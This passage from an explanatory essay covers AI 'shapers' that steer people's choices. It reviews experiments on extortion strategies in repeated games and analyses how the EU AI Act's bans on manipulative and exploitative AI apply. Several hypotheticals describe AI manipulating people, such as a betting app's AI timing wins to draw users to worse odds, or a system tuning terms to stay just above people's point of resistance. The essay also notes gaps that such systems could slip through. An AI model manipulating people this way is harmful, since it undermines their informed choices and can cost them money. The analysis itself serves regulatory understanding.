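The extorters outscored all their human partners, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extorters. Refusing to cooperate also cost the students money. Against the stronger extorter, a student who cooperated 10% less lost about 1.1 euro cents a round, while the extorter lost about 2.9. The extorter's loss was about 2.6 times the student's, close to the ratio of 3 that the extorter's formula implies.

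Hilbe and colleagues doubt that people held back simply because they had too little time to learn that cooperating would earn them more. The generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives, yet people learned to cooperate with them. More than half of the participants said that a concern for equality had influenced their decisions.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the extorters always opened by defecting and the generous programs by cooperating. A person's cooperation also had a slightly more visible effect on the generous programs. It raised the strongly generous program's chance of cooperating next by 64 to 82 percentage points, depending on the program's own last move, compared with 54 to 69 points for the strong extorter.

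Habit could also explain part of the result. People cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program cooperated, and 22.0% after it defected. Someone who mostly copies the other player's last move will withhold cooperation from an extorter without judging its terms unfair. Whether the cause was habit or principle, it gave people protection that a naive learner's update rule does not provide.

Resisting an extorter doesn't always bring better terms. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, the extorters were people, who could win a €10 bonus. Their partners again gave up money to resist them, but the extorters did not become more cooperative. Without the bonus, the extorters would have earned less than generous players did.

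People also give in more when their partner has power over them. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes a game in which some players could replace a partner. The 13 who used this power to extort others earned an average of 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the 16 who did not. The extorters' partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people often tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

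People therefore shouldn't be treated as naive learners who accept any terms that pay slightly more than refusing. However, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found conditions in which extortion paid better than generosity, so people's resistance to unfair terms has limits. A shaper trained on data in which people withdrew when repayments fell too low could also learn to keep repayments just high enough to prevent this. People's willingness to punish unfairness would then protect them less than it would against a partner that hadn't learned how they respond.

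### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act prohibits some of this conduct. Article 5(1)(a) of the act, which has applied since February 2025, bans manipulative AI practices when four conditions are met:

1. **An AI system.** Someone places it on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. **A technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
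3. **A distorted decision.** The aim or effect is to change people's behaviour substantially by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. **Significant harm.** This causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets the ban, although they don't bind the courts. The ban applies only if all its conditions are met and there is a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's ability to choose.

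According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the ban applies even if nobody intends the manipulation, although the word "purposefully" suggests that someone must. This matters for shaping because agents like those of Weis and colleagues learned to steer others without being designed to.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to people's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, with the aim or effect of substantially distorting their behaviour. The ban applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, but it doesn't require a manipulative or deceptive technique. A system that openly pressed people in severe debt into ruinous loans could break this rule.

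The bans are still in force after this year's changes to the act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release from June, describes simplification measures that keep the law's main provisions. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the act on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports. On 2 December, new bans took effect on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum fine for breaking them is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to the bans on manipulation and exploiting vulnerabilities.

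### Applying the ban to a shaper

Suppose a betting app offers two games, and an AI system times the small wins so that users come to prefer the game with worse odds. Like the adversary with the two squares, it places most of the other game's wins at times when users are unlikely to play that game.

The app clearly uses an AI system. Its technique is probably manipulative, because users see each win but not the rule that decides when wins appear. The company might reply that it only set the system to maximise revenue, but if FPF is right, that wouldn't be enough to exempt it from the ban.

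The third condition compares what users decided with a baseline, which is what they would have decided otherwise. A regulator could estimate that baseline from users whose wins came at random. If 70% of the first group's bets went to the worse game and only 50% of the random-win group's did, the system probably caused the difference. The regulator would still have to show that the system had impaired users' ability to make an informed decision, and hadn't simply offered them a more enjoyable game.

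The requirement of significant harm excludes the most cases. Losing a few cents in an experiment wouldn't meet it, but losing one's savings to the betting app would. A steering system like the fair trustee would normally be lawful, even if it influenced people in ways they didn't notice, because it does no serious harm. Akbulut and colleagues would still count process harm if a system undermined people's reasoning. They use a broader standard than the act's in their own tests, partly because small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society.

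That problem would arise if the store in the earlier example used an AI system to steer 100,000 shoppers, rather than their buying agents, into small overpayments. Because Article 5(1)(a) also mentions harm to a group, a regulator could argue that the harm should be measured by the total loss. The store would answer that adding up trivial losses doesn't make them significant.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities has gaps too. In the financial decisions Sabour and colleagues studied, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful option, but low self-esteem isn't on the act's list. A shaper could also find out who is easiest to steer without recording anyone's age or income. A regulator might be able to show that the system exploited a listed vulnerability if most of those people turned out to be children or deeply in debt, but couldn't rely on this ban if they were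 merely trusting.

Both bans concern the behaviour of people, so they don't protect competing algorithms. A company doesn't break them just because its pricing agent exploits a rival's naive learner, however much money the rival loses. Market law can also cover dealings with algorithms, since its rules on misleading trades applied to trades with Timber Hill's robot.

The hardest case is when a person relies on an agent. If a store steers a household's buying agent into overpaying, the household loses money, but the agent made the decision. A regulator would have to show that the steering also distorted one of the household's own decisions, such as whether to keep using the agent. If the household never looked at what the agent was buying, there may be no such decision.
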